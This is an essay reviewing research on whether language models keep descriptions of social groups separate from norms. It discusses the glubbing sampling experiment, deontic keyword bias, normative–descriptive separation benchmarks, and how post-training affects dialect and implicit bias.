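Adults show this tendency too. *Should Individuals Think Like Their Group?* (Roberts, Ho and Gelman, 2021) tested 303 children and adults on groups with different beliefs. Overall, participants tended to disapprove of group members who disagreed with their group. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* cites a survey of adults in 30 European countries about behaviour such as casual sex and paying cash to avoid tax. The more common respondents thought a behaviour was, the more justifiable they tended to find it. But the influence could run the other way, since people who see nothing wrong with avoiding tax may assume that everyone does it.

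Tworek and Cimpian offer an explanation that resembles Haslanger's. People tend to explain a regularity by the features of the things involved and to overlook history and circumstance. For example, they may think people give roses on Valentine's Day because roses are beautiful, and it then seems right to give roses. Five studies with 629 children and adults supported this account.

The children's reasoning makes some sense. When everyone in a group follows the same arbitrary practice, the group may well have a rule about it, so a newcomer who copies the others will avoid some trouble. But the shared practice is evidence only that the group *has* a rule, which is a descriptive claim. The children's phrase "that's not allowed" leaves open whether the rule is a good one.

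### What text can reveal

Text alone can give a reader many clues about whether a sentence describes or prescribes. Words like "should" and "must" usually signal a prescription, and percentages usually signal a description. The type of document also helps, since "nurses wear blue" is probably a rule in a hospital's dress code and an observation in a visitor's diary.

What people write about exceptions is often the best clue to whether a sentence describes or prescribes. If one person writes "nurses wear blue" and another answers "I saw one in green", the reply "Oh, then I was wrong" shows that the first sentence was a description, while "She'll be in trouble" shows that it was a rule. Text contains many such exchanges, and a system that learns from whole passages could in principle use them. A system that only counts neighbouring words would lose most of this information.

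But many sentences have no such follow-up. "Nurses are kind" on a recruitment poster could be praise, a generalisation or a job requirement, and its writer may not have decided which. The most faithful representation of such a sentence would leave its meaning open, as a careful human reader would.

A model may also have little need to distinguish describing from prescribing. Where common behaviour is also approved, it can predict what people will write without working out which they are doing. Text about speeding offers many examples that separate the two, because speeding is common but people still condemn it. Text about male nurses offers fewer, since much of it comes from times and places where they were both rare and unwelcome.

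## Whether learned representations separate "is" from "ought"

Speeding shows what a model would have to keep apart. Many drivers speed, a newspaper columnist may write that speed limits are for the timid, and most readers may still disapprove of driving fast past a school. A model that separates "is" from "ought" needs internal states that carry distinguishable information about three things:

- what is common, such as how many drivers speed
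- what people say, such as the columnist's opinion, with the columnist's name attached
- what people approve of, and which people they are

The model also has to apply each kind of information to the questions it bears on. Suppose a story mentions that a town has installed cameras and hardly anyone there speeds any more. The model's answer to "Do people here speed?" should change, while its answer to "Do people here think speeding is wrong?" should stay roughly the same. If the story says instead that the townspeople no longer mind speeding, the answer to the second question should change more.

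A model could pass this test without holding any values. A town's disapproval of speeding is a fact about the town, and by Hume's Law that fact alone doesn't imply that the town is right. The test therefore concerns the *non-evaluative* sense of "neutral".

### Finding information with a probe

Researchers often look for information in a model's internal vectors by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from those vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may never use it.

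Suppose a model represents each behaviour with two numbers, one for how common it is and one for how much people approve of it. Speeding is (0.8, 0.2) and giving blood is (0.1, 0.9). To answer "Should people do this?", the model multiplies the first number by 1 and the second by 0, then adds the results, so speeding scores 0.8 and giving blood scores 0.1. A probe could recover approval perfectly from the second number, even though the model's answer depends only on how common the behaviour is.

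To show that a model uses the number for approval, researchers have to change that number and check whether the answers that should depend on it change too. This is harder in a real model, where a strong enough push along any of many directions will change the output, perhaps through states the model never enters on its own. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) addresses this difference between steering a model and explaining how it normally works. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) adds that causal interpretations of a model's features often can't be falsified, and that one feature can mean different things in different contexts.

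In 2022, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues reported a "moral direction" in BERT's representations that ordered actions roughly from those people consider wrong to those they consider right. They used it to steer another model away from toxic text. This was good evidence that text carries information about approval, but an ordering from killing to greeting could also reflect how pleasant the actions are. Testing whether a model separates what is common from what is approved of requires cases like speeding, which is common but disapproved of.

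### A rant about programmers

Embeddings with one fixed vector per word do badly at separating "is" from "ought", which is why Harald Korneliussen worried in his comment to Princeton CITP that a rant against a stereotype could strengthen it.

Suppose "programmers" appears within a few words of "men" 60 times in a collection of text, and near "women" 20 times, a ratio of 3 to 1. Someone then adds 40 essays that each contain the sentence "Stop assuming that programmers are men." The ratio rises to 100 to 20, or 5 to 1. "Stop" and "assuming" now also appear near "programmers", but the counts don't show that these words are used to reject the claim that programmers are men.

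If the 40 essays instead contained the sentence "Women are programmers too", the ratio would fall to 60 to 60. It would fall just as far if they contained complaints that too many women are programmers. The association depends on which words writers use, whatever they think of the link.

A context-sensitive model can use the rest of the passage to infer the writer's attitude, and training rewards this. Suppose half the passages mentioning the assumption endorse it and half condemn it, and the next sentence begins with "But" after 20% of the endorsements and 80% of the condemnations. A model that ignored the writer's attitude would do best by giving "But" a probability of 0.5, for an average penalty of 0.69. A model that tracked the attitude could give 0.2 after endorsements and 0.8 after condemnations, which would lower the average penalty to 0.50.

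Reports are harder for a model to interpret than rants, because the speaker may not believe the words. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) uses test cases in which what a person says differs from what she believes. In one, Robin reads her notes aloud although she has looked for herself and believes the opposite. Similarly, a teacher might read out a 1950s textbook's views on women's work without sharing them. A model that attributed those views to the teacher would have failed to separate what she said from what she thinks.

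### Truth, belief and stereotype inside models

Some evidence suggests that models track truth internally. As *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) recounts, Marks and Tegmark found that large language models represent truth as roughly a single direction. Li and colleagues had earlier made models more truthful by intervening along such a direction. An intervention is better evidence than a probe alone that a model uses the direction, though the worry about steering still applies.

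The direction may track what a model treats as true, which can differ from the facts. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that this may be true of probes it trained on true and false statements and then applied to models' own answers. The probes' readings helped predict whether a model would retract a mistake. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false claims in models and used probes to find that the models represented those claims more like known truths than known falsehoods. A model that had read enough false articles about crime by immigrants might therefore represent the claims in them as true, even if it cleanly separated "is" from "ought".

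Stereotypes have proved hard to locate inside models. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) found that switching off individual neurons in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 did not significantly reduce stereotyped output. The paper's explanation is that one neuron can help represent several unrelated concepts, so switching it off removes only a small part of a stereotype and damages other things. It recommends sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's vectors as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) analyses internal representations of stereotypes about six categories, including age, disability and sexual orientation.

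A "stereotype" feature that became active for both "most nurses are women" and "nursing is no job for a man" would be evidence that the model connects the two sentences. Researchers would still need to find out whether anything else in the model distinguishes them, and whether the model's answers depend on that difference.

### Predictions that become acts

Some representations may not have separate "is" and "ought" parts. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) argues that certain representations describe and direct at the same time. Her simplest example is a hen's food call, which indicates that there is food here and brings the chicks to eat it. The call connects directly with action, so the chicks needn't combine a belief about food with a desire to eat to work out what to do. Millikan considers such representations more primitive than beliefs and desires, which are useless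 without some capacity for inference.

She suspects that people also grasp social roles this way, so that thoughts about "what a woman does" or "what a teacher does" both describe and prescribe. She suggests that this helps hold societies together. A single sentence can also both describe and prescribe. When a university catalogue includes the sentence "Professors will hold office hours every day during registration week", students learn what to expect and professors learn what they have to do. Millikan accepts that people can also separate the description in a norm from the prescription. But if she is right about unreflective thought, people wrote many sentences about women and teachers without separating the two.

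Millikan was writing about animals and people, but *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) applied her account of language to models. Extending her pushmi-pullyu idea to next-word prediction is a further step, but it seems to fit. During training, a model might give "she" a probability of 0.95 after "the nurse said that". The text is already written, so if the prediction is wrong, training changes the model, just as Anscombe's detective corrects his record. When a chatbot writes a story, a program draws a word using the same kind of probability and adds it to the page, so the text follows the prediction, as the shopping follows the list.

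An obvious objection is that this confuses a representation with its use. The 0.95 describes what writers do, and a linguist could read it without generating any text. It becomes an instruction only when the chatbot uses it to write. Millikan would resist this distinction, since she holds that "there is no such thing as content without mood or attitude". She thinks that what a representation is about depends on its function, which is roughly whatever earlier examples did that explains why they kept being reproduced.

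Yet her own account of function seems to support the reply, at least for a base model. Training keeps a base model's numbers because they predicted text well, regardless of what happens when someone later draws words from them. Post-training instead keeps numbers that produce responses people or programs rate highly. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues more generally that training can supply the functions that theories like Millikan's require. A chatbot's predictions are therefore better candidates for pushmi-pullyu representations than a base model's.

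Even a chatbot's prediction directs only which word to write. An instruction to write "she" for a nurse implies that nurses should be women only if somebody treats the output as a guide. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that language models represent a class of "appropriate" text, which their makers construct by filtering data and rewarding some responses. On his account, a model's output is mostly fiction, but it can become performative, meaning that it does something in the world, when people adopt it. For example, a hospital might paste a chatbot's draft about the nurse and "her tunic" into its dress code. On this account, values can enter when developers decide what counts as appropriate and again when people use the output.

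### The pull towards an ideal

Experiments can test whether a model's output leans towards what it has learned to treat as good. In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) adapted experiments on people, including Bear and Knobe's work on normality. They invented a hobby, "glubbing", so that GPT-4's only information about it would come from the prompt.

The prompt listed the hours that 100 people spent glubbing, with a mean of about 45, and gave each person a grade from A+ to D-. The best grades went to the longest hours in one version, the shortest hours in another, and hours near the mean in a control version. The researchers asked GPT-4 to "pick a sample number of glubbing hours", and separately to report the average. They ran each version a hundred times.

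| Hours with the best grades | Average that GPT-4 reported | Mean of its picks |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 44.94 | 46.72 |
| Shorter | 44.99 | 36.50 |
| Near the mean | 45.01 | 44.95 |

The researchers measure the shift by subtracting the pick from the reported average and reversing the sign if the ideal lies above the average. A positive result means a shift towards the ideal.

- Shorter hours are better: 44.99 − 36.50 = 8.49
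- Longer hours are better: −(44.94 − 46.72) = 1.78

Both picks shifted towards the good grades, though the downward shift was almost five times as large. When the researchers left out the grades or assigned them at random, the picks didn't shift significantly.

GPT-4 met one part of the test for separation, since it could report the correct average when asked directly, whatever the grades were. But the grades affected its answer to a question that didn't mention them. This may be because the question is ambiguous, as somebody who provides a list of graded hours and asks for a number may want a good one. The effect persisted when Sivaprasad and colleagues tried other wordings and even explicitly instructed the model to avoid it, which makes ambiguity a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

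They also asked GPT-4 three questions about each of 500 familiar quantities. For television, they asked for the average number of hours a person watches in a day, the ideal number, and simply "the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day". GPT-4 gave usable answers, with different values for average and ideal, for 444 quantities. For 304 of these (68%), its answer to the third question was on the ideal side of its average, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

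This larger test is weaker evidence than the glubbing test, because many everyday quantities are skewed. If nine callers wait 5 minutes for customer service and one waits 55, the average wait is 10 minutes but the typical wait is 5. The ideal wait is also short, so a model that answered "5" would count as leaning towards the ideal even if it had only given the typical value.

The pull toward the ideal seems to arise even without post-training. Four of the five Llama base models showed a statistically significant pull, and the fifth narrowly missed significance. The post-trained version of each model showed it more often, with the share rising from 73% to 78% for the largest Llama 3 model. A model's ideals can also differ from people's. The correlation between GPT-4's shifts and those of human participants was −0.02.

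The picks may not be random samples. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%. Over 200 separate calls, it chose A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single answer, it gave the right proportions. Base models also sampled badly, but less so. A model's pick may therefore be closer to its top answer than to a random draw from what it has learned. In that case, Sivaprasad and colleagues' result would mean that the grades changed GPT-4's top answer, which is still a failure to keep what is typical separate from what is good. Similarly, a chatbot could correctly report that 13% of nurses are men but never write about a male nurse.

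Sivaprasad and colleagues had GPT-4 play a doctor and estimate recovery times for 35 sets of symptoms. In 26 cases, its estimate differed from its own average in the direction of its ideal. The ideal was usually shorter than the average, so a hospital that relied on these estimates might send patients home too early.

In the part of the study closest to social categories, GPT-4 rated six short descriptions of high-school teachers on a seven-point scale for how average, how ideal and how good an example of a teacher each was. The mean ratings were 2.75 for average, 3.66 for ideal and 3.86 for good example. Ratings for grandmothers showed a smaller gap in the same direction. The teacher ratings suggest that GPT-4's picture of a teacher is closer to a good teacher than to an ordinary one, but one of the questions behind the last rating used the phrase "good example", which invites a judgement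 of quality. Sivaprasad and colleagues suggest that the same pull towards the ideal underlies gender and demographic biases in models, but these experiments didn't test that hypothesis.

### "Must" and "should"

Besides leaning towards an ideal, a model can confuse "is" with "ought" by treating any sentence with the grammar of a rule as a rule. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to everyday sentences that imposed no obligation, and asked six models whether each sentence was "deontic", meaning concerned with obligation. The models labelled at most 4% of the original sentences deontic, but between 54% (a small Llama model) and 98% (GPT-4o) of the altered ones.

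Saying yes isn't obviously a mistake, because "You must try the soup" has the form of an obligation and a linguist might well call it deontic, though nobody has a duty to try the soup. The wording of the question made a large difference. When Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o and two other models said yes to almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without "must". Other models' answers still depended on whether the sentence contained "must".

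The comparison with people is more telling. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (a clear one), people and GPT-4o gave these average ratings:

| Sentences | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday, without a word such as "must" | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| Everyday, with one | 3.33 | 4.90 |
| About duties, without one | 3.11 | 0.30 |
| About duties, with one | 4.17 | 4.95 |

The keywords influenced people too, but GPT-4o's ratings depended on almost nothing else. It gave very low ratings to duties that the text left implicit. In one of the study's examples, a father of two updates his children's emergency contacts at school, which most readers would recognise as part of a parent's job. Rules about social categories are often implicit too. "Boys don't cry" contains no "must", so a model that relied on keywords would treat it as a claim about how boys behave.

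The models did better when Park and colleagues gave them two examples of obligations and two of non-obligations, chosen so that the keywords didn't indicate which was which, and asked them to explain their reasoning. On average, they then labelled 28% of everyday sentences with keywords as obligations, down from 88%, while still labelling 95% of real duties as obligations. So the models had much of the information they needed but weren't using it by default. In another test, on 110 stories about people who were unable to meet an obligation, the keywords had no consistent effect on whether models judged that the person still had to comply. A bias in labelling sentences therefore doesn't always carry over to reasoning about a situation.

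### What onlookers would do and should do

Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of "would" with "should" in *Beyond Right and Wrong*. They asked 871 people in the United States how onlookers would react, and how onlookers should react, to 450 everyday violations of social norms, such as wearing a brother's underwear. The onlookers were close friends and relatives, acquaintances, or strangers. The possible reactions included gossip, confrontation, telling an authority and doing nothing. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered the same questions.

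The researchers used F1 to score how well the models predicted whether people would choose some kind of punishment. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses a punishment or predicts one that people didn't choose.

| Onlookers | What they would do | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Close friends and relatives | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Acquaintances | 0.56 | 0.46 |

Another passage in the paper gives averages of about 0.8 and 0.7 for what onlookers would do, which would widen the gaps. Rai and colleagues conclude that models are better at picking up regularities in behaviour than at representing the expectations behind them.

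That may be right, but F1 also depends on how often people choose punishment. Suppose a model correctly predicts 80% of the punishments and wrongly predicts punishment in 20% of the other cases. If people choose punishment in 60 cases out of 100, the model has 48 hits, 12 misses and 8 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.83. If they choose it in only 30, the model has 24 hits, 6 misses and 14 false alarms, and its F1 drops to 0.71, although its accuracy on each kind of case hasn't changed. People in the study expected onlookers to gossip but didn't think they should, so punishment may well have been rarer among the "should" answers, which could explain part of the gap.

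The content of the answers is better evidence. When the question changed from "would" to "should", the models' answers shifted from gossip to confronting the person. People preferred restraint in both cases, and for strangers, 60% of their answers were to do nothing. The models had learned that "should" calls for a different answer from "would", but their "should" answers were harsher than what people approve of.

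Rai and colleagues also swapped men's and women's names in the situations, but this made no robust difference to people's answers, so the study provides little evidence on whether models have learned stricter rules for one sex. They suspect that the harshness comes partly from text that contains more moral outrage than everyday tolerance, and partly from post-training that rewards decisive answers. They couldn't tell which mattered more, because all six models had been through post-training.

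## How further training changes what models say about groups

Developers use post-training to make models helpful and inoffensive. In principle, it could also let a model keep its picture of the world while people control how it acts, as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues recommended in 2016. Suppose Greg and Jamal have identical résumés. If someone asked such a model how employers would treat them, it would answer that Jamal is likely to get fewer interviews. If an employer asked it whom to interview, it would ignore their names. Its descriptions would be neutral in the *accurate* sense and its decisions in the *equal* sense.

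### Predicting what people do

Comparing a base model with the assistant its developer made from it is one way to find out what post-training does. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares 120 such pairs, using 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games. The players bargained over a sum of money, haggled over a price, decided whether to trust a seller, or decided whether to cooperate with a partner who might betray them. The researchers gave each model the rules and the history so far, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the possible decisions, such as "accept" and "reject". The better predictor was the model whose probabilities correlated more strongly with people's choices.

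Base models won 213 of the 235 usable comparisons with post-trained models. The format doesn't explain this result, because base models still won about five times as often as they lost when both models received the same plain text, and when both received the chat format that only the post-trained model had learned.

The result reversed when there was no history to react to. Post-trained models won 57 of 71 comparisons on single-round games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. They also won the opening round of the bargaining games, 61 to 32, but base models won the later rounds, 82 to 4.

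Shapira and colleagues attribute this to what human raters reward. In one-round games, people's choices followed game theory's recommendations fairly well (a correlation of 0.62), and post-trained models' predictions were closer to those recommendations than base models'. Over many rounds, people bluff, bear grudges and retaliate. Raters tend not to approve of such behaviour, so a model trained to win their approval predicts it too rarely.

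The usual mathematics of training on ratings shows how this could happen. In the ideal case, the new probability of a response is proportional to

old probability × exp(r / β)

where r is the response's rating and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its old probabilities. Suppose a seller has just cheated a buyer, and a base model gives a probability of 0.4 to the buyer purchasing again and 0.6 to the buyer refusing. If forgiveness gets a rating of 1 and refusal 0, and β is 0.5, training multiplies the 0.4 by about 7.4 and leaves the 0.6 alone. After rescaling so that the two add up to 1, the probability of forgiveness is 0.83. The model now expects a much more forgiving buyer, although nothing new has happened in the game.

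Anyone who knew the ratings could divide by the same factors and recover the old probabilities. In that sense the formula changes a model's output without destroying the information it had learned, and Shapira and colleagues believe this is what happened. They point out that a model with generally damaged abilities would have done worse everywhere, including on the lotteries. That is a good argument against general damage, but a model could keep information about how people choose lotteries and still lose information about how they bear grudges. When the researchers explicitly prompted the models to predict what a human would do, base models still predicted better in 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation. If the post-trained models had kept the information, this prompt did not bring it out.

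These are findings about strategic choices, not social categories. A model could misjudge how people bargain and still describe correctly how employers treat immigrants.

### Who is likely to get the job, and who should

In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tested six models on social categories directly, using 697 scenarios about hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. Each scenario has two people with identical qualifications. One belongs to groups that have historically done well in that setting, and is usually a white man. The other might be a Black working-class woman or a transgender applicant of colour. For each pair, the models answered one question about what was *likely* to happen and another about what *should* happen.

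The study turns the answers into three rates:

- The *normative engagement rate* is the share of "should" questions on which the model treats the two people equally or declines to choose between them.
- The *normative leakage rate* is the share of "likely" questions on which it does the same.
- The *normative–descriptive separation* is the engagement rate minus the leakage rate.

A model that always predicted unequal treatment and always recommended equal treatment would have a separation of 1 − 0 = 1. A model that gave equal answers to everything would score 1 − 1 = 0, as would one that never did. In hiring, two of the models scored as follows:

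- Claude Opus 4.6: 0.15 − 0.03 = +0.12
- GPT-OSS 120B: 0.03 − 0.10 = −0.07

These scores look poor because both models nearly always preferred one of two identical candidates, but they were mostly following an instruction. The "should" question in hiring, housing and a few education scenarios ended with "You must select one candidate". When Bhargava and colleagues deleted that sentence, Opus 4.6's rate of equal answers in those scenarios rose from 0.22 to 0.94, and GPT-OSS 120B's rose from 0.04 to 0.76. The table gives the average separation over all six settings.

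| Model | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.55 | +0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.52 | +0.76 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.42 | +0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.06 | +0.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.14 | +0.02 |

Four of the six models partly managed to describe discrimination without practising it. In customer service, Opus 4.6 always recommended equal treatment but predicted it only 2% of the time.

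GPT-5.5 gave equal answers to both questions. In hiring, it never predicted that either candidate was more likely to get the job, although the résumé experiment that Caliskan and colleagues drew on had found that employers favoured European-American names. Its answers were neutral in the *equal* sense but not the *accurate* one. OpenAI might defend this as caution, because nobody can know what will happen to two particular applicants, and the benchmark counts a refusal to predict as leakage. Still, GPT-5.5 would be little help to a charity that asked where its clients were likely to face discrimination.

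This difference does not show up on a more familiar test, the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ). It has questions such as who failed to understand a discussion, a man with a new briefcase or a man in a wheelchair. Unless the text contains the answer, the right response is that there isn't enough information. All six models answered between 91% and 95% of BBQ questions correctly, and GPT-5.5 had the highest score.

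### How firm the separation is

The order of the candidates mattered more than their race or sex when a model had to pick one. On a scale from +1 (always choosing the candidate from the historically favoured groups) to −1 (always choosing the other), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.68 in hiring when the favoured candidate was listed first and −0.91 when the order was reversed. The average of the two scores, about −0.11, measures its lean by group, and half the difference between them, about 0.80, measures its lean towards whoever came first. Testing only the first order would have suggested that Sonnet strongly preferred white candidates, when it slightly preferred the others. All six models favoured the candidate listed first, and in hiring all six leaned towards the marginalised candidate when scores were averaged over both orders.

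Small changes in wording also affected the results. In a shortened version of the prompts, removing the word "likely" changed a model's average separation by up to 0.46. GPT-OSS 120B's average fell from about 0.51 to 0.06, apparently because "what does each get?" is easier to read as a request for a decision. No model's average changed sign, but the models' ranking changed. An employer who words a request loosely could therefore get a prediction of discrimination when they wanted a recommendation, or the reverse.

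A model can have a high separation even if its descriptions are inaccurate, because the score doesn't depend on which person the model predicts will do better. Most of the unequal outcomes that Opus 4.6 predicted in education favoured the marginalised student. Those answers raised its score as much as the opposite prediction would have.

Equal treatment is also a disputable target for "should" questions. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that supporters of affirmative action, or of Rawls's priority for the worst off, might want a model to choose the marginalised candidate when qualifications are equal. The separation score would penalise a model that did so consistently. It measures one kind of fairness, largely the kind that US discrimination law uses, and can't show that this kind is the right one.

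The ranking also calls for some caution because Claude models came top in a study where one Claude model wrote the scenarios and another classified the answers. The classification seems sound, since a human annotator agreed with it on 98.8% of a sample and an OpenAI model agreed on 99.2%. The scenarios might still suit other Claude models. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have newer models than the ones tested, including the two that classified answers for the study.

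### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

GPT-5.5's reluctance to describe differences fits a pattern other researchers had found in older models. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by never distinguishing between groups. This finding is the evidence behind Daniel Ho's complaint about "unfettered blindness".

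Wang and colleagues sort such tests into three kinds. *Descriptive* tests cover facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. *Normative* tests cover value judgements, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. *Correlation* tests, such as choosing the nurse's pronoun, leave the purpose open. For example, nothing in the prompt "The woman worked as" indicates whether a model's completion should match the workforce or an ideal.

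Their own test has 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half descriptive and half normative. In half of each kind, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the rest it treats them alike. For example, the right answer to one legal question is that a synagogue hiring a director may consider only Reform Jews, rather than only Presbyterians.

The study gives each model two scores. *Difference awareness* is how often the model draws the right distinction between groups when a question requires one. *Contextual awareness* is the share of the model's distinctions that were both correct and called for. If a model draws the right distinction on 600 of 1,000 questions that need one, and wrongly distinguishes between groups on 200 of 1,000 that don't, its difference awareness is 600 / 1,000 = 0.6 and its contextual awareness is 600 / (600 + 200) = 0.75. A model that never distinguished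 between groups would have a difference awareness of zero, even if it did well on most older tests.

Two of the ten models, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, scored at least 0.95 on existing fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on these. More capable models were better at recognising when a distinction was appropriate, but no better at drawing the distinctions the questions required. Stanford HAI's summary of the work, *AI's Fairness Problem* (2025), also describes some everyday failures. For instance, a Claude model answered that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women, and Gemini advised that a synagogue must treat Catholic and Jewish applicants alike when it hires a rabbi.

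Wang and colleagues added four published "debiasing" instructions to the prompts of three larger models. One warned that the law forbids taking protected characteristics into account. The instructions were about how to treat people, but they reduced difference awareness in nearly every case, even on factual questions. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was.

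The descriptive half of the test is more convincing because an occupation's share of women doesn't depend on anyone's politics. The normative half includes questions about whether to make extra efforts to recruit underrepresented groups, and an opponent of affirmative action would grade many of the answers differently. The instructions were also given only in the prompt, so the results show how easily a request for fairness there can lead a model to get a fact wrong, but they can't show that post-training has the same effect.

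### The same thought in another dialect

Post-training suppresses some prejudice, though raters can correct only the prejudices they notice. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) gave 77 models sentence openings such as "We are" to complete. Nearly all the base models clearly favoured the writer's own group and disparaged outsiders, while only some of the post-trained models did.

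Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, looked for bias that raters might miss. They adapted a linguistics experiment in which people judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. They gave models short texts in African American English and in standard American English, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy", with no mention of race. The model then completed a sentence such as "a person who says [text] tends to be", and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave various adjectives after each dialect.

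Researchers tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. For the three older models, the five adjectives most strongly associated with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three words were also among the top five that Americans chose for African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant", when asked directly about African Americans, but only negative ones when given text in the dialect that didn't mention race.

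The dialect also affected decisions. In one imaginary trial, the only evidence was a text from the defendant, and the models convicted 68.7% of the time when it was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For a defendant who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty over life in prison 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Real courts don't convict people on such limited evidence, so the percentages can't predict what would happen in a real trial, but they show that the associations can influence models' decisions as well as the adjectives they choose.

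Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of training on human ratings by comparing GPT-3, which lacked this training, with its successor GPT-3.5, which had it. The table shows how favourable the models' top adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A direct mention of African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Text in African American English only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

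Further training greatly changed how models responded to direct mentions of a group, but its effect on how they responded to dialect was too small to distinguish from chance. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that this training hides racism without removing it.

The researchers used Appalachian English and text with random errors to test whether the models were responding negatively to informal or non-standard writing in general, and neither explained the results. The comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 is weaker evidence because it involves only one pair of models, which may differ in other ways too.

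Post-training may overlook prejudice against a dialect. According to Hofmann and colleagues, the common collections of human ratings contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that reward models, which many developers use to score a model's responses during post-training, often give lower scores to text in African American English. If so, post-training may also add to the prejudice.

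A newer test supports the main result but doesn't fit all of the explanation. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three post-trained models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence, politeness and aggression. The tweets in African American English got worse ratings, and the gap widened when a model rated both versions together. This is worrying for hiring, where a program usually has to compare applicants. However, the gap didn't widen consistently in other Llama models the researchers tried.

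In Kondapally and colleagues' study, the gap also grew when the prompt named the dialects. By Hofmann and colleagues' account, naming them should have triggered the models' training against racism and made the ratings more equal. The two studies don't quite conflict, though, because Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as people, whereas Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect and asked about a tweet. A model could have learned to praise a group of people without learning to judge fairly how some of them write.

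Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the difference by training a small Llama model to give each tweet in African American English the same score as its standard version. This reduced the gap for several traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but not consistently when it compared them.

### Passing the direct test

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap without using dialect. GPT-4 did almost perfectly on direct tests, and chose "not enough info" on 98% of the BBQ questions that lacked the information needed to answer. The researchers then gave it and seven other post-trained models a written version of the Implicit Association Test. Each model had to write one of two labels, such as "black" or "white", after every word in a list.

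In one example, GPT-4 put "white" after all eight positive words and "black" after all eight negative ones. In another, it gave physics, engineering and maths to "boy", and literature, music and the arts to "girl", though it also gave chemistry and biology to "girl". Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found the expected association for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

The researchers also gave the models small decisions to make. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple called Julia and Ben, then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Julia the weddings workshop, though it would have rejected the claim that women are bad at managing people if asked directly. Across the 21 stereotypes tested, these decisions again disadvantaged the stereotyped group for 19, although the effects were weaker than in the word lists.

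The word lists show the direction of an association better than its strength. If a model always wrote its more likely answer, even a slight tendency to pair "black" with bad words would produce that pairing eight times out of eight.

"Black" and "white" name colours as well as racial groups. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) examined this ambiguity by comparing Llama 3 base models with their post-trained versions. The table shows how often the 70-billion-parameter models linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons.

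| Task | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a statement of the link | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Choosing "black" or "white" for a word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

An unbiased model would agree with hardly any of the statements and would choose "black" for about half of the bad words. Post-training moved the model closer to this ideal on the direct task but further from it on the indirect one. But when Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the post-trained model chose the Black name for only 38.5% of the bad words, a bias in the opposite direction. Its behaviour seems to have depended on whether the task was recognisably about race.

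### Has the representation changed?

Sun and colleagues tested whether a smaller Llama 3 model represented "black" and "white" as races or colours. They copied the model's internal vectors for these words from the word-list task into a new prompt, where the model had to answer whether a blank referred to race or colour. If the vectors represented race, "race" should become a more likely answer. The score is the rise in the probability of "colour" minus the rise in the probability of "race", so a positive score indicates colour and a negative score indicates race.

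| Source of the vectors | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" in the word-list task | −0.02 | 0.19 |
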